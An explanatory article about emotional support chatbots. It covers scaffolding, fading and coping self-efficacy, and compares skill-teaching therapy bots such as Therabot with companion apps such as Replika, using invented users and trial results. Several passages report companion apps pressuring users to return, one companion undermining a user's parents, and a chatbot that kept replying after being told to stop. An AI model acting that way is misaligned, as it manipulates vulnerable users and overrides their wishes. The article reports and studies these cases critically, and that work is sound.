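# Emotional support agents that teach coping skills and plan to be needed less

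## What scaffolding, fading and coping self-efficacy mean

An emotional support agent is a conversational AI system that people use for comfort, coping or company, whether or not its makers intended that use. Some agents lead the user through exercises taken from psychotherapy. Others, such as Replika, offer a continuing relationship with an artificial character. Many people also describe their troubles to a general-purpose chatbot like ChatGPT. Designers of all these systems face a question that teachers have faced for much longer: whether to aim to make their help unnecessary. A tutor helps a child with long division so that the child can later do it alone. An agent could likewise teach people to cope with distress and plan for them to need it less. Most of the vocabulary for discussing this kind of design comes from research on teaching, and the rest from psychology.

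Estimates of how many people use chatbots for emotional support depend on the question asked. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, found that 10% use chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. About half of US adults use chatbots, so the 10% is roughly one chatbot user in five. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher figure for Britain, where 33% of 2,028 adults surveyed had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, mostly through general-purpose chatbots. But that question was broader, and it counted people who had done so only once in the year. The respondents had also signed up for a month-long experiment with a chatbot, which may have drawn people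 already comfortable with the technology. Only 8% used AI in these ways weekly, which is close to Pew's 10%.

Younger adults are more likely than older ones to use chatbots this way. But in a second survey, from June 2026, 49% of adults under 30 thought chatbots do more to hurt than to help people who use them for loneliness, while 23% thought they do more to help (Pew Research Center, *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*, 2026).

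### Scaffolding

Scaffolding is temporary help that lets a learner do what they cannot yet do alone. The term goes back to *The role of tutoring in problem solving* (Wood, Bruner and Ross, 1976), a study of how a tutor taught young children to build a pyramid out of 21 wooden blocks. The tutor won the child's interest, simplified the task, kept the child working towards the goal, pointed out the features that mattered, kept frustration down and demonstrated steps. Carl Hendrick notes in *We Need to Talk About Scaffolding* that three of these six jobs concern motivation, and that people who borrow the idea tend to overemphasise the other three. An agent that deals with distress should not neglect the motivational jobs.

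Wood later sorted a tutor's moves into five levels of help, set out in his 2002 lecture *The Why? What? When? and How? of Tutoring*. The table pairs them with what an agent might do for Owen, an invented user. Owen works in a building firm's accounts department and panics before the Monday meeting, where he has to present the week's costs to eight colleagues.

| Level of help | With the blocks | With Owen, ten minutes before the meeting |
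|---|---|---|
| 1. General remark | Tells the child to have a go | Asks how he wants to handle this one |
| 2. Specific hint | Suggests looking for the next biggest blocks | Reminds him that slow breathing helped last week |
| 3. Hint with a pointer | Gives the hint and points at the right blocks | Gives the reminder and brings up the note he wrote about it |
| 4. Choice of next step | Offers two blocks to choose from | Offers two minutes of breathing or writing out his first sentence |
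| 5. Demonstration | Joins the blocks while the child watches | Counts every breath for him and writes the sentence |

When a learner gets stuck, the tutor helps at once, moving to a higher level of help if that doesn't work. Once the learner succeeds with help, the tutor drops to a lower level the next time. Wood called this contingent tutoring and thought it extremely hard to do, because the tutor has to remember how much help worked last time and then give less.

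The evidence for giving more help after failure and less after success is weaker than the rule's reputation suggests. In 1978 Wood and two colleagues compared contingent tutoring with three other methods in 32 children, eight per method, and reported an enormous advantage for contingent tutoring. Hendrick reports that when Nienke Smit and colleagues at Utrecht University repeated the experiment with 285 children, in a study published in 2025, children whose tutors followed the rule did no better than children who got demonstrations, spoken instructions, or an alternation between the least and the most help. Smit suspects that inattention partly explains the result, since many of the children lost interest in the task. In 2002 Wood cited about twenty other studies that he read as mostly favourable, so the rule may still hold in some settings, but designers should not treat it as a proven algorithm.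 The Utrecht experiment did not test the larger idea that help should shrink over weeks and then stop.

### Fading

That larger idea is fading, the planned and gradual withdrawal of help as the learner's ability grows. Collins, Brown and Newman (1986), in *Cognitive Apprenticeship*, took it from the anthropologist Jean Lave's account of a West African tailoring shop. An apprentice there first watches the master work, then tries the job himself with reminders and help. Once he grasps the job, the master cuts back to hints and corrections and leaves him to practise. Watching matters because it gives the apprentice a picture of the whole job, which he can use to check his own work when the master is away.

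Collins and colleagues wanted to teach reading, writing and mathematics in this way, but a reader's thoughts can't be watched like a tailor's stitches, so teacher and pupil both have to think aloud. Emotional support has the same difficulty. In one method they admired, pupils and teacher take turns leading a discussion of a paragraph, and the teacher gradually prompts less. *Cognitive Apprenticeship*, a later article by Collins, Brown and Ann Holum published by the American Federation of Teachers, reports a pilot study with poor readers. Their comprehension scores rose from 15% to 85% after about twenty sessions. Six months later their scores had fallen to 60%, and a single session brought them back to 85%. This suggests that a skill can outlast the help but still need occasional practice with a teacher, though a pilot in reading doesn't show that the same is true of coping with panic.

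Pea (2004), in *The Social and Technological Dimensions of Scaffolding and Related Theoretical Concepts*, makes fading part of the definition of scaffolding. He calls help that never fades distributed intelligence, meaning that a person and a tool get something done together and nobody expects the person to manage it alone. He doesn't object to this, because people do many things with computers that they could not do otherwise, and fading would be pointless there. By his test, an agent that calms a user down every Monday for three years is not scaffolding, however well it works.

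Developers of teaching software have worked on this problem for decades. An intelligent tutoring system is a program that teaches a well-structured skill, such as algebra or geometric proof, and keeps a running estimate of what the learner can do. It tracks the learner's steps, errors, speed and requests for hints, and uses that record to choose the next hint or problem. These systems are attractive partly because of cost. Apprenticeship takes far more teaching per learner than a school can provide, and in *Cognitive Apprenticeship & Instructional Technology* (1989), Collins argued that computers make it affordable again.

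In *Agentic AI and Pedagogical Best Practice*, Woollaston, Flanagan and colleagues (2026) argue that AI tutors should move from explicit corrections to subtle hints and finally to no cues. They also describe a "fading" problem with chatbots. A chatbot adapts to whatever the learner types, so help runs through the whole exchange and it is hard to tell when and how to withdraw it. The software also has to distinguish lasting mastery from finishing today's task. This is harder for Owen's agent than for an algebra program, because the program has every line of the student's working, while the agent has only what Owen types before and after the meeting.

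Wood and his wife Heather built a computer tutor that gave help only on request, largely because it seemed simplest to let the user decide. But in the research on help-seeking that Wood reviewed, the children who struggle most are on average the least likely to ask for help when they are in trouble, and they make poorer use of the help they get.

### Two kinds of coping

An emotional support agent would teach coping. In *Stress, Appraisal, and Coping* (1984), the psychologists Richard Lazarus and Susan Folkman used the word for whatever people think and do to handle demands that strain or exceed their resources. They divided coping by its purpose into problem-focused coping, which is meant to change the situation that causes the distress, and emotion-focused coping, which is meant to manage the distress itself.

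Owen can change the problem by asking his manager for the agenda on Friday, preparing answers to the likely questions, or asking to present first so that he doesn't sit dreading his turn. He can also manage the feeling by slowing his breathing or reappraising the thought that everyone will take him for a fraud. Most people mix the two, and neither is better in general. Changing the problem makes sense when the person has some control over it. After a bereavement there may be little to change, so coping is mostly a matter of managing the feeling. Emotion-focused coping also includes avoidance. If Owen calls in sick every Monday, he will feel better that morning but learn nothing about handling meetings.

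A conversation with an agent tends to focus on the user's feelings more than the problem behind them, since a user can calm down inside the chat but has to leave it to talk to a manager. Practice outside the conversation also seems to matter. *Mental Health Smartphone Apps* (Bakker, Kazantzis and colleagues, 2016) cites a meta-analysis that compared therapy with and without homework, meaning exercises the client does between sessions. Therapy with homework had better results by 0.48 standard deviations, a moderate effect. That figure comes from therapy rather than apps, and the paper says its own recommendations, which include encouraging activities away from the phone, still needed trials in apps.

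### Coping self-efficacy

People can know a coping skill and never use it because they doubt that they can do it. In *Self-efficacy*, Bandura (1977) defined self-efficacy as the conviction that one can carry out the behaviour that a result requires, and distinguished it from the belief that the behaviour works. Owen, for example, may be sure that slow breathing calms people but equally sure that he could never do it with eight colleagues looking at him. On Bandura's account, self-efficacy affects whether people try to cope, how much effort they make and how long they persist when it is unpleasant. Coping self-efficacy is this belief applied to stressful situations, though a confident person who lacks the skill will still fail.

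Bandura traced the belief to four sources:

- Mastery experience, which he called performance accomplishments, is having done the thing oneself.
- Watching others cope also raises the belief, and it works better when the person one watches visibly struggles and then succeeds than when an expert makes it look easy.
- Persuasion means other people's assurances that one is able to cope.
- Bodily state counts because people take a pounding heart as a sign that they are not up to the situation.

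Persuasion is the easiest of these for a chatbot to supply. An agent can repeatedly tell Owen that he can do this. Bandura expected little from such assurances on their own, because a belief based only on them fades at the first failure, which also discredits whoever gave them. Assurances help more when they come with practical aids that make success likely.

Mastery experience is the strongest source of self-efficacy because it is direct evidence that a person can cope. In the studies Bandura reviewed, people with phobias improved more when they faced the feared thing than when they imagined facing it. Imagining the threat calmed the body's reaction to imagined threats but not to real ones, while facing the real threat calmed both. Rehearsing a meeting in a chat window is presumably closer to imagining the threat than to facing it. The evidence is old and comes largely from fears of things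 that are fairly safe. Repeated exposure to Owen's manager is poor advice if the manager really does humiliate people.

Success raises self-efficacy when people credit it to their own skill, but the more outside help they had, the more likely they are to credit the help instead. Bandura also observed that people can act boldly where they feel protected and keep all their doubts about situations where they don't. For Owen, having the agent open on the phone in his pocket could be that kind of protection. He might get through ten meetings and conclude that he can manage them as long as he has the phone.

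Bandura recommended giving people strong help first, so that they can do the thing at all, then removing the aids and having them practise independently in varied circumstances. He disagreed with some of his contemporaries, who inferred that people must struggle with little or no visible help if they are to believe in themselves. His approach is close to what the tailors do, but he adds another reason for withdrawing help, which is that it lets learners find out that the skill is their own.

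### Owen, from full guidance to coping alone

In January Owen opens the app at ten to nine with his heart racing and types that he can't go in. The agent gives him level 5 help. It counts his breaths for two minutes, writes him an opening sentence and tells him to read the costs off the sheet. He gets through the meeting. That evening he writes that he would never have managed without the agent. He is probably right, so the success has done little for his belief in himself.

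Over the next few weeks Owen takes on more of the work. He chooses between two exercises, and later he writes down the frightening thought and answers it himself. The agent also asks what sets off the panic, and the trigger is questions he has not prepared for. So he asks his manager for the agenda on Fridays and goes through the figures with a colleague. After each meeting the agent asks him what he did, and he has to describe his own part in it.

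In March they agree to drop the Monday morning session. Owen spends ten minutes on Sunday evening typing out his own plan, and the agent adds only what he has missed. He leaves the phone in his desk drawer. The first meeting under this arrangement goes worse than the three before it. His hands shake and he loses his place, but he slows his breathing, finds the line again and finishes. On Bandura's theory, this meeting may raise his coping self-efficacy more than the smoother ones did, because he has no aid to credit for getting through it.

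In April he tries the same things on a client call, and then in a meeting he has to chair. In May the finance director thoroughly criticises his forecast in front of everyone, and the following Monday the panic is back. Owen returns to the app. The agent asks what worked in March rather than starting again at level 5. When he can't think of anything, it reminds him of the breathing and the Friday agenda, which turns out to be enough. By the end of June he has stopped opening the app before meetings. When the costs look bad one week, he rings his colleague the night before the meeting.

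## Deciding whether independence is the right aim

Owen got what he wanted by needing the app less. But he had one well-defined fear, a weekly chance to practise and a colleague he could ring. A designer has to decide whether the same aim suits people whose troubles are less clearly defined, or who simply like talking to the agent.

### The argument for independence

The case for the aim rests on four premises:

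1. Distress comes back.
2. The agent may be missing, or different, when it does.
3. Coping skills that people learn in one situation help them in others.
4. Most people, if they thought about it, would want to be able to cope without the agent.

If all four are true, an agent that only comforts people leaves them worse prepared than one that also teaches them.

Distress comes back in most people's lives, but often in a different form. A man who talks to a chatbot for three weeks after his father's funeral may next need help years later, over a divorce. So the fact that distress recurs is a reason to teach coping skills only if those skills carry over to different problems.

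Agents do disappear and change. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) recalls the closure of the companion app Soulmate, whose users described losing a relationship. Some reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping. A new version of a model can have a similar effect. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) followed 18 Americans who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support. One had spent months building a romantic companion. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, he felt that the company had "lobotomized" her, and the copy he made on another platform was not the companion he knew.

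Day to day, though, an agent is available more often than a friend. *What Happens When People Turn to Chatbots for Therapy?* (Vecchione, 2025) describes people who turned to a chatbot during a panic attack at two in the morning, when no friends were awake. A company could also solve part of the problem by keeping old versions running or letting users take their history elsewhere. Neither measure would help Owen in a meeting where he can't look at his phone.

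The least secure premise is that skills carry over. Bandura saw that people's confidence can stay limited to situations where they feel protected, and the poor readers in Collins's pilot study lost part of their gains. Therapy offers some encouraging evidence. *Investigating Care Dependency and Its Relation to Outcome (ICARE)* followed patients in an intensive day programme for depression, whose feelings of dependence on care fell steadily between week 2 and week 8. So intensive help doesn't have to make people more dependent on it. But the study doesn't establish why these feelings fell, and a questionnaire about dependence doesn't show whether anyone coped better with a new problem.

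There is little direct evidence about what people would want on reflection. Several of Vecchione's participants tried to limit their own use, and one said that endless conversation doesn't help someone who wants to move forward. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) reports that its participants started out preferring humans to AI for emotional support, but warns that use may weaken that preference. People might therefore answer differently after a year of chatting than they would have before it.

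Users may also want to be able to cope on their own and still want to talk to the agent, just as people who can cook still eat out. The four premises support giving users that ability, but not reducing the number of conversations for its own sake.

Psychotherapists already work towards an ending. Under the American Psychological Association's ethics code, quoted in The Trust's *client termination*, psychologists end therapy when it becomes reasonably clear that the client no longer needs it. The Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy's *6 strategies for ethical termination of psychotherapy* calls reaching the agreed goals the most desired reason for finishing. But most of Vecchione's participants had never agreed on a goal. They came to a chatbot for work or school tasks and drifted into personal matters, often without noticing.

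### Friends don't try to become unnecessary

One view is that support is good in itself. People like talking over the day with a friend who listens, and nobody thinks the friendship has failed because they still ring each other every week after ten years. On this view, an agent that teaches coping skills to someone who wanted to be heard isn't giving them what they came for. In *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026) analysed Reddit discussions and sorted what users wanted from chatbots into three psychological needs: relatedness, competence and autonomy. Coping skills mainly serve competence, and people continue to need relatedness however skilled they become.

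In *The Four Loves*, C. S. Lewis (1963) held that giving should aim to put the recipient in a state where he no longer needs the gift, as parents feed children so that they can soon feed themselves. In a passage that LitCharts' *Charity Quotes in The Four Loves* reprints, he also warned that people who need to be needed will keep others needy or invent needs for them. A company that depends on repeat use has a commercial incentive to do the same.

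But Lewis thought friendship was different. In a passage excerpted in Brain Pickings' *C.S. Lewis on True Friendship* (2014), he called it unnecessary, like philosophy or art, and one of the things that make survival worthwhile. The two views are compatible, because if friendship never depended on need, removing the need doesn't end it. Owen could go on chatting to the agent about football long after he has stopped needing it on Mondays. The objection applies to a design that counts those chats as a failure, but not to teaching him to handle the meeting.

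### People depend on each other

A deeper objection is that independence is the wrong ideal for human beings. Care ethics is a moral theory that starts from relationships and the needs of people who depend on others. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Care Ethics* traces it mainly to the psychologist Carol Gilligan and the philosopher Nel Noddings in the mid-1980s. Kittay (2011), in *The Ethics of Care, Dependence, and Disability*, writes as a philosopher and as the mother of a grown daughter who cannot speak or do anything for herself without help. She worries that independence is a "mere fiction" for everyone, not only for disabled people, and that praising it makes carers and their work invisible.

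Kittay discusses a more modest idea of independence from the disability campaigner Judy Heumann, who took it to mean making one's own decisions, whoever does the physical work. Kittay replies that this still leaves out people who can't easily make decisions. She also points out that American disability law treats the billions of dollars that dependency costs as a problem, so independence is partly a way to save money. A health service that buys an agent designed to be needed less could have the same motive.

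Social baseline theory makes the related claim that being with others is the brain's normal condition, so people who face a threat alone have to spend extra effort. Gross and Medina-DeVilliers (2020) review the evidence for this in *Cognitive Processes Unfold in a Social Context*. The best-known experiment put women in a brain scanner under threat of an electric shock. *Communal Coping in Couples With Health Problems* reports that threat-related brain activity fell more when they held their husband's hand than when they held a stranger's, and that it fell most in the happier marriages. A later experiment found a similar effect with friends and dating partners. If the theory is right, coping alone always takes more effort than coping with others. But these experiments tested the hand of someone close, and they don't show that a chatbot counts as company in the same way.

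The evidence that bears most directly on design comes from couples. Feeney (2007), in *The dependency paradox in close relationships*, tested whether people become more self-sufficient when their partner accepts their dependence, for example by responding sensitively when they are distressed. One might expect the reverse. She ran two studies and measured acceptance and independence in several ways:

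- Both members of each couple reported on them.
- Observers watched the couples interact in the laboratory.
- Participants worked on a task individually while the experimenters varied the help that came from their partner.
- Feeney followed couples for six months to see how they pursued goals independently.

The results all pointed the same way. People whose partners accepted their dependence when they needed support were less dependent and functioned more autonomously.

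Other research on couples partly supports this. *Helping Each Other Grow* (Overall, Fletcher and Simpson, 2010) followed 47 couples for a year after observing them discuss what they wanted to improve about themselves. People whose partners helped them more also improved themselves more. Carnegie Mellon University reports a later study by Feeney's team in which people with supportive spouses were more likely to take on a rewarding challenge. Much of this evidence is correlational, though, and capable people may be easier to support.

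Help can also make people try less hard. In three online experiments described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Got a Goal?*, Gráinne Fitzsimons and Eli Finkel studied what happens when people think about a partner's support. In one, 52 women thought about how their partner helped them with either their health and fitness or their career. Those who thought about help with health then planned to put less effort into getting fit that week than the others did. In another, students who had thought about a partner's help with their studies spent longer on a puzzle before starting an academic task. Fitzsimons adds that relying on a partner for one goal can free up energy for other goals.

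Constant soothing may also be a poor fit for some people. *Theoretical Boundary Conditions of Partner Buffering in Romantic Relationships* notes that some people want continual calming from their partner and remain unmotivated to develop their own skills. The diary-style research in *Dependent, but not Perfectionistic, Dysfunctional Attitudes Predict Worsened Mood and Appraisals* found that people with strongly dependent attitudes felt worse after emotional support from a partner.

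Feeney measured independence as her outcome, and her work supports it as an aim but counts against pursuing it by holding back comfort so that people learn to manage. Her result is nevertheless often treated as a reason to doubt the aim itself. If it carries over to agents, which nobody should assume, an agent ought to respond to distress first and teach afterwards.

Care ethics is also compatible with the aim, as long as the user becomes independent of the agent and not of everyone. When Owen rings his colleague, he is depending on a person. Kittay cites Gilligan's finding that some girls thought of dependence as the opposite of independence and others as the opposite of isolation. A user who stops using an agent and talks to nobody has become independent of it but is also isolated.

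### An adult who wants company

Maureen, another invented user, is 71. She plays bowls on Thursdays, sees her daughter on Sundays and talks to a companion app for an hour every evening because she enjoys it. If the app started giving shorter replies and suggesting breathing exercises, she could fairly ask who had decided her evenings were a problem, since many adults watch television for longer than that and nobody tries to wean them off it.

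Researchers who study dependence on AI would mostly leave her alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how chatbot use can disempower people, does not count affection for an AI or long emotional conversations as dependency if the person still functions independently and has other support. Nguyen and colleagues likewise reserve "overreliance" for reliance that becomes compulsive or exclusive, or that reduces a person's autonomy. They examined 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Replika and Character.AI, excluding pure role-play. Behaviours related to overreliance appeared in 63.2% of the conversations, but visible harm appeared in only 10.5%. A designer who stepped in at every such behaviour would interrupt many people who show no visible harm, although a transcript can't reveal every harm.

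But the app may have helped to create the wish for company. Participants in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) described companions that expressed needs. One constantly asked for reassurance that his user loved him. When another user's parents opposed her trip to a concert, her companion told her they might not understand how much the trip meant to her. But when one user said she would like to go out and talk to people instead, her companion agreed that she should. General-purpose chatbots can be hard to leave too. One of Vecchione's participants told a chatbot to stop the conversation and ask no more questions, but it still replied.

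If Maureen's app pressured her to come back every evening, her return would be weak evidence of what she wants. That would justify removing the pressure, but not gradually withdrawing a companion that never pressured its user.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its chatbot, Claude, to behave, offers a reasonable test. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, as when someone wants code but doesn't want to learn programming. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Anthropic wants Claude to provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support. An agent could do that for Maureen without cutting her evenings short. It could also offer to teach her something and accept her refusal.

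### Users with nowhere else to go

Some people use an agent because they can't get anything better. One of Vecchione's participants had stopped therapy because of the cost. Another could not afford $200, or even the reduced rate that an online therapy company offered. A third wished she had a person to talk things through with. Vecchione and colleagues cite an average wait of 48 days for behavioural health services in the United States, and they warn that what looks like overreliance may reflect the failure of every other kind of support. For these users, independence from the agent could mean going without help.

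Research on ordinary mental health care fits this explanation. In *Patients' care dependency in mental health care*, patients' sense of being dependent on treatment correlated most strongly with feeling that they had no alternatives (0.60), and much less with their emotional bond to the therapist (0.24). These correlations don't establish cause, but they suggest that finding people alternatives might reduce dependence more than taking support away would.

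A scarcity of therapists is a good reason to teach coping skills, because people without a therapist have to rely on their own skills more often. But it doesn't justify withdrawing the agent, since coping skills don't replace treatment for a serious illness and some groups would come to harm if support faded. Designers should therefore make withdrawal depend on what other support the user has. Vecchione and colleagues recommend milder limits, such as stopping points that users set and a slower pace when a conversation gets long or repetitive. These limits would reduce overuse without removing the help.

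### Where the comparison with tutoring breaks down

Much of the case for fading comes from teaching, but emotional support differs from tutoring in ways that affect the design:

- There is no answer key. When software helps people make decisions, they rely on it too much if they accept a wrong output. Nguyen and colleagues point out that emotional use has no equivalent threshold. An agent can't mark Owen's feelings right or wrong, so it needs some other sign that he is ready for less help.
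- The user may revise the goal. A pupil can't usually decide that long division was a mistake, but Owen might decide in April that he would rather have a job without presentations. That could be avoidance or good sense, and the agent may not be able to tell which.
- The agent doesn't control the stress. A tutor can choose a problem slightly harder than the last one. In May, Owen's finance director chose the problem.
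- The tests come in moments of distress. Vecchione and colleagues found that users tried to correct flattering chatbots by asking for pushback, and they argue that this is hardest to keep up when people are distressed. Coping skills probably have the same weakness, so a good plan typed on a calm Sunday doesn't prove that Owen can use it on Monday.
- The relationship may do part of the work. In psychotherapy, the working bond between therapist and client is among the most robust predictors of improvement. Vecchione and colleagues doubt that rapport with a chatbot is equivalent. But if it does any of the same work, fading removes part of the treatment. A tutor who teaches a child to build a pyramid doesn't have this problem, because the blocks stay up when she leaves the room.

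### Four aims to choose from

A designer who accepts some of these objections still has to build something. There are at least four aims to choose from.

The first is independence from the agent, where the user learns to cope and then stops using it, or nearly stops. This suits an agent built for one problem that can end, such as panic before meetings, and a user who came to solve it. It also best protects the user if the company closes or changes its product. It suits Maureen badly, and it could be dangerous for someone with no other support.

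A designer can instead aim to keep users able to cope without the agent while they continue to use it. The agent teaches skills and occasionally checks that the user can manage alone, but it doesn't try to reduce how often they talk. The four premises support this much and no more. This aim lets Owen keep chatting about football and leaves room for an occasional refresher. The risk is that a skill goes unused when the agent is always available. Unless the designer tests whether users can cope alone, any amount of use can seem compatible with that ability.

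Comfort on request is a simpler aim. The agent gives the support people ask for and teaches coping skills only if they want to learn. This respects what they came for and makes sense after a bereavement. Feeney's findings give some reason to hope that comfort helps people become independent anyway. But Owen might still rely on such an agent to count his breaths three years later.

The last possibility is to let users choose among these aims and change their minds later. This is the best answer to the objection that the designer is overruling adults, and it allows for goals that change. Some people want the choice, since Vecchione's participants were already writing their own instructions to make chatbots less flattering. But many users never open the settings, and those who would gain most from skill teaching may be the least likely to select it, like the struggling children who didn't ask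 Wood's tutors for help. So the designer still has to pick a default. The safest is to build users' capability while they continue to use the agent, because this prepares them for its absence without forcing that absence on them. The agent should ask about the choice on a calm day rather than ten minutes before a meeting, and ask again every few months.

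## Choosing between a skill-teaching therapy bot and a companion app

A designer who wants to build users' capability as they use the agent can start from either a skill-teaching therapy bot, built around psychotherapy exercises, or a companion app such as Replika. Hindustan Times' *AI Enters the Mental-Health Chat With Little Scientific Evidence Behind It* gives an industry estimate of more than 100 mental-health bots. Some offer support with everyday stress, and others act more like therapists.

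### How the two designs differ

Woebot, whose app has since closed, and Wysa are the best-known early therapy bots. Both used cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to notice and change the thoughts and habits that feed their distress. According to *The Digital Mirror*, Woebot helped users identify their emotions and taught them ways to cope, while Wysa was better at giving specific exercises. *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth* describes two early trials of Woebot. In one, it reduced depressive symptoms by 0.44 standard deviations more than a self-help e-book did over two weeks. In the other, it did no worse than a clinician-led CBT group over four weeks.

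Those bots kept largely to scripts. Newer ones use language models and can answer whatever a user types. The psychiatrist Michael Heinz and the clinical psychologist Nicholas Jacobson began work on Therabot at Dartmouth College in 2019. Ash is a commercial bot from the startup Slingshot AI. Among companion apps, Replika gives each user an artificial friend, partner or mentor, and Character.AI lets people talk to a huge range of characters, many made by other users.

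| | Skill-teaching therapy bot | Companion app |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of a session | Work on a problem or practise an exercise | Company and comfort |
| Memory | What the user has tried and how it went | The user's life and the shared history |
| Persona | A guide that is plainly software | A friend, partner or fictional character |
| Who starts contact | The bot, on a schedule, or the user | Often the user, with rewards for coming back |
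| How a conversation ends | The exercise is over, or the user has made progress | The user leaves |
| What counts as success | Fewer symptoms | The user feels better and returns |
| What the customer pays for | A course of help | Continued access to the character |

Real products mix features from both columns. Therabot has a cartoon face, and Heinz told Valley News (2026) that he wants it to be warm enough for someone in distress to talk to, but not so convincing that they forget it is a machine. He accepts that people may become attached to it anyway. Like Replika, Therabot is available day and night. Dominic Candido, a psychologist not involved in the project, worries that constant access can make people dependent, so he lets his own patients contact him between sessions in an emergency but not to ask a question. A bot that answers at three in the morning can help someone practise a skill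 when they need it, which a weekly therapist can't do, but it also means the user never has to try the skill alone.

Ash's makers have been the most explicit about not wanting to build a companion. In Tech Brew's *This well-funded chatbot wants to be your therapist*, co-founder Neil Parikh says that Ash ends a session once it judges that the user has made a certain amount of progress. "We don't want to build your best friend or your companion," he says, and he wants Ash to help people build real-world relationships. These are a founder's claims about his own product, which was free at launch but which the company planned to charge for later. Even if they are accurate, ending a session is only a modest step toward being needed less, because Owen could still need another one every Monday.

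Tech Brew reports that Slingshot also keeps training Ash on user feedback. If people rate the sessions that feel nicest more highly, that training may gradually make Ash more like the companion Parikh doesn't want.

Companion apps make no promise that users will eventually stop needing them. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) describes Replika's gamified interface, which rewards use and advertises a subscription. People spend nearly four times as long with AI companions as with chatbots such as ChatGPT, according to *Human 2.0*. Heavy use is a success for a companion app, but in a therapy bot it could mean that the teaching isn't working.

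Still, companions can give people comfort and company that an exercise may not. One participant in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) had an emotional breakdown before an exam, and messaging her AI companion helped her feel at peace. Another said that her companion's steady presence made her more emotionally stable and helped her keep taking her medication. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews a study in which a companion eased loneliness more than journaling, YouTube or a task-based assistant, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. In another study, though, daily texting with a companion reduced loneliness less than daily texting with a randomly chosen peer. The human pairs had met briefly beforehand, which may have helped.

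Neither column of the table includes the previous section's measure of success, which is whether the user can cope without the agent. A person's symptoms can improve because they have learned something or because they have someone or something to talk to every day.

### Therabot against a waiting list

The best-known trial of a therapy bot that uses a language model leaves that question open. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau recruited 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, gave 106 of them Therabot and put the other 104 on a waiting list. The app prompted users daily for four weeks, and they then kept it for another four weeks without prompts.

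National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* reports that depression scores on a standard nine-question scale fell by 6.13 points among Therabot users after four weeks, compared with 2.63 points among people on the waiting list. After eight weeks, the falls were 7.93 and 4.22 points. Clinicians treat a fall of 5 points as meaningful. Therabot users also improved more than the waiting-list group on anxiety, by 0.84 standard deviations at four weeks and 0.79 at eight, and on concerns about weight, by 0.82 and then 0.63.

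The difference in depression scores was 3.5 points while Therabot was sending prompts and 3.7 points a month after the prompts stopped. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to gradually withdraw an agent, since users didn't get worse again once Therabot stopped contacting them. But they could still open it whenever they liked throughout the trial.

Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* gives a more striking figure, an average 51% reduction in symptoms among people with depression. That figure includes improvement from any cause over eight weeks. People on the waiting list improved by more than half as much without Therabot, so the bot can't account for the whole 51%.

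A benefit is also easier to show against a waiting list, because participants know whether they are being treated. Therabot's users sent 260 messages on average and spent 6.18 hours with the bot, so some of the benefit may have come from the attention rather than from CBT. A companion app provides attention too. Heinz and colleagues call for a trial with an active control, meaning a comparison group that also gets something to do. About a quarter of the participants were having other treatment as well.

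Users in the trial rated their working relationship with Therabot 3.59 on average, similar to ratings from patients in ordinary outpatient therapy. Jacobson said the team had not expected people to treat the software almost like a friend. People also used it more at bad times, such as the middle of the night. Some users were disappointed when the trial ended, and Heinz's team now builds a formal hand-off into the end of each study. A therapy bot can produce some of the attachment that people associate with companion apps, and its designer has to plan how users will stop using it.

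Therabot produced these results under human supervision. Trained staff checked its messages after it sent them, stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and corrected 13 inappropriate replies. As of August 2026, Therabot was available only in research studies. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reports that several more trials were finishing or about to start.

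### Four weeks with a warmer or colder chatbot

The British experiment by Kirk and colleagues is the most careful test of a companion-like manner. They made five versions of one language model, Llama-3.1-70B, using a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's internal activity to push its replies in a chosen direction. The coldest version was formal and avoided any hint of a relationship, while the warmest joked, expressed feelings, claimed experiences of its own and showed investment in the user.

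The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 adults to these versions. Participants talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed personal and emotional topics, and half debated British policy. The researchers also randomized whether the model remembered earlier conversations.

In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, as people got used to the relationship-seeking versions and came to like the others more than they had at first. They never found the relationship-seeking versions more helpful.

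By contrast, users of the relationship-seeking versions were more attached to the AI. Their separation distress, measured by asking how sad they were that the week's conversations were over, was 6 points higher. It rose over the month for everyone, but faster for users of those versions, and most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose access. Meanwhile, they felt less and less understood. Kirk and colleagues found that 23% of participants wanted the AI more while liking it less. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more person showed this pattern.

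None of this came with better emotional or social health. After a month, people who had used the warm and cold versions were equally well off on both measures. People who had talked about their feelings had very slightly worse emotional health than people who had debated policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. A comparison with people who had only one session suggests that the policy debaters had improved, rather than that the others had got worse.

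Three details matter for someone designing a therapy bot:

- Attachment peaked at moderate warmth. If 0 is the unmodified model and 1 the most relationship-seeking version, the peak was near 0.5, and the median model released in 2025 sat at about 0.28. A therapy bot that is pleasant without gushing may be close to the manner that people get most attached to.
- The coldest version was no cure. Participants could choose to say goodbye to their AI at the end, and 15.8% of those who said goodbye to the coldest version felt worse afterwards. With the other versions it was 2.0% to 3.5%.
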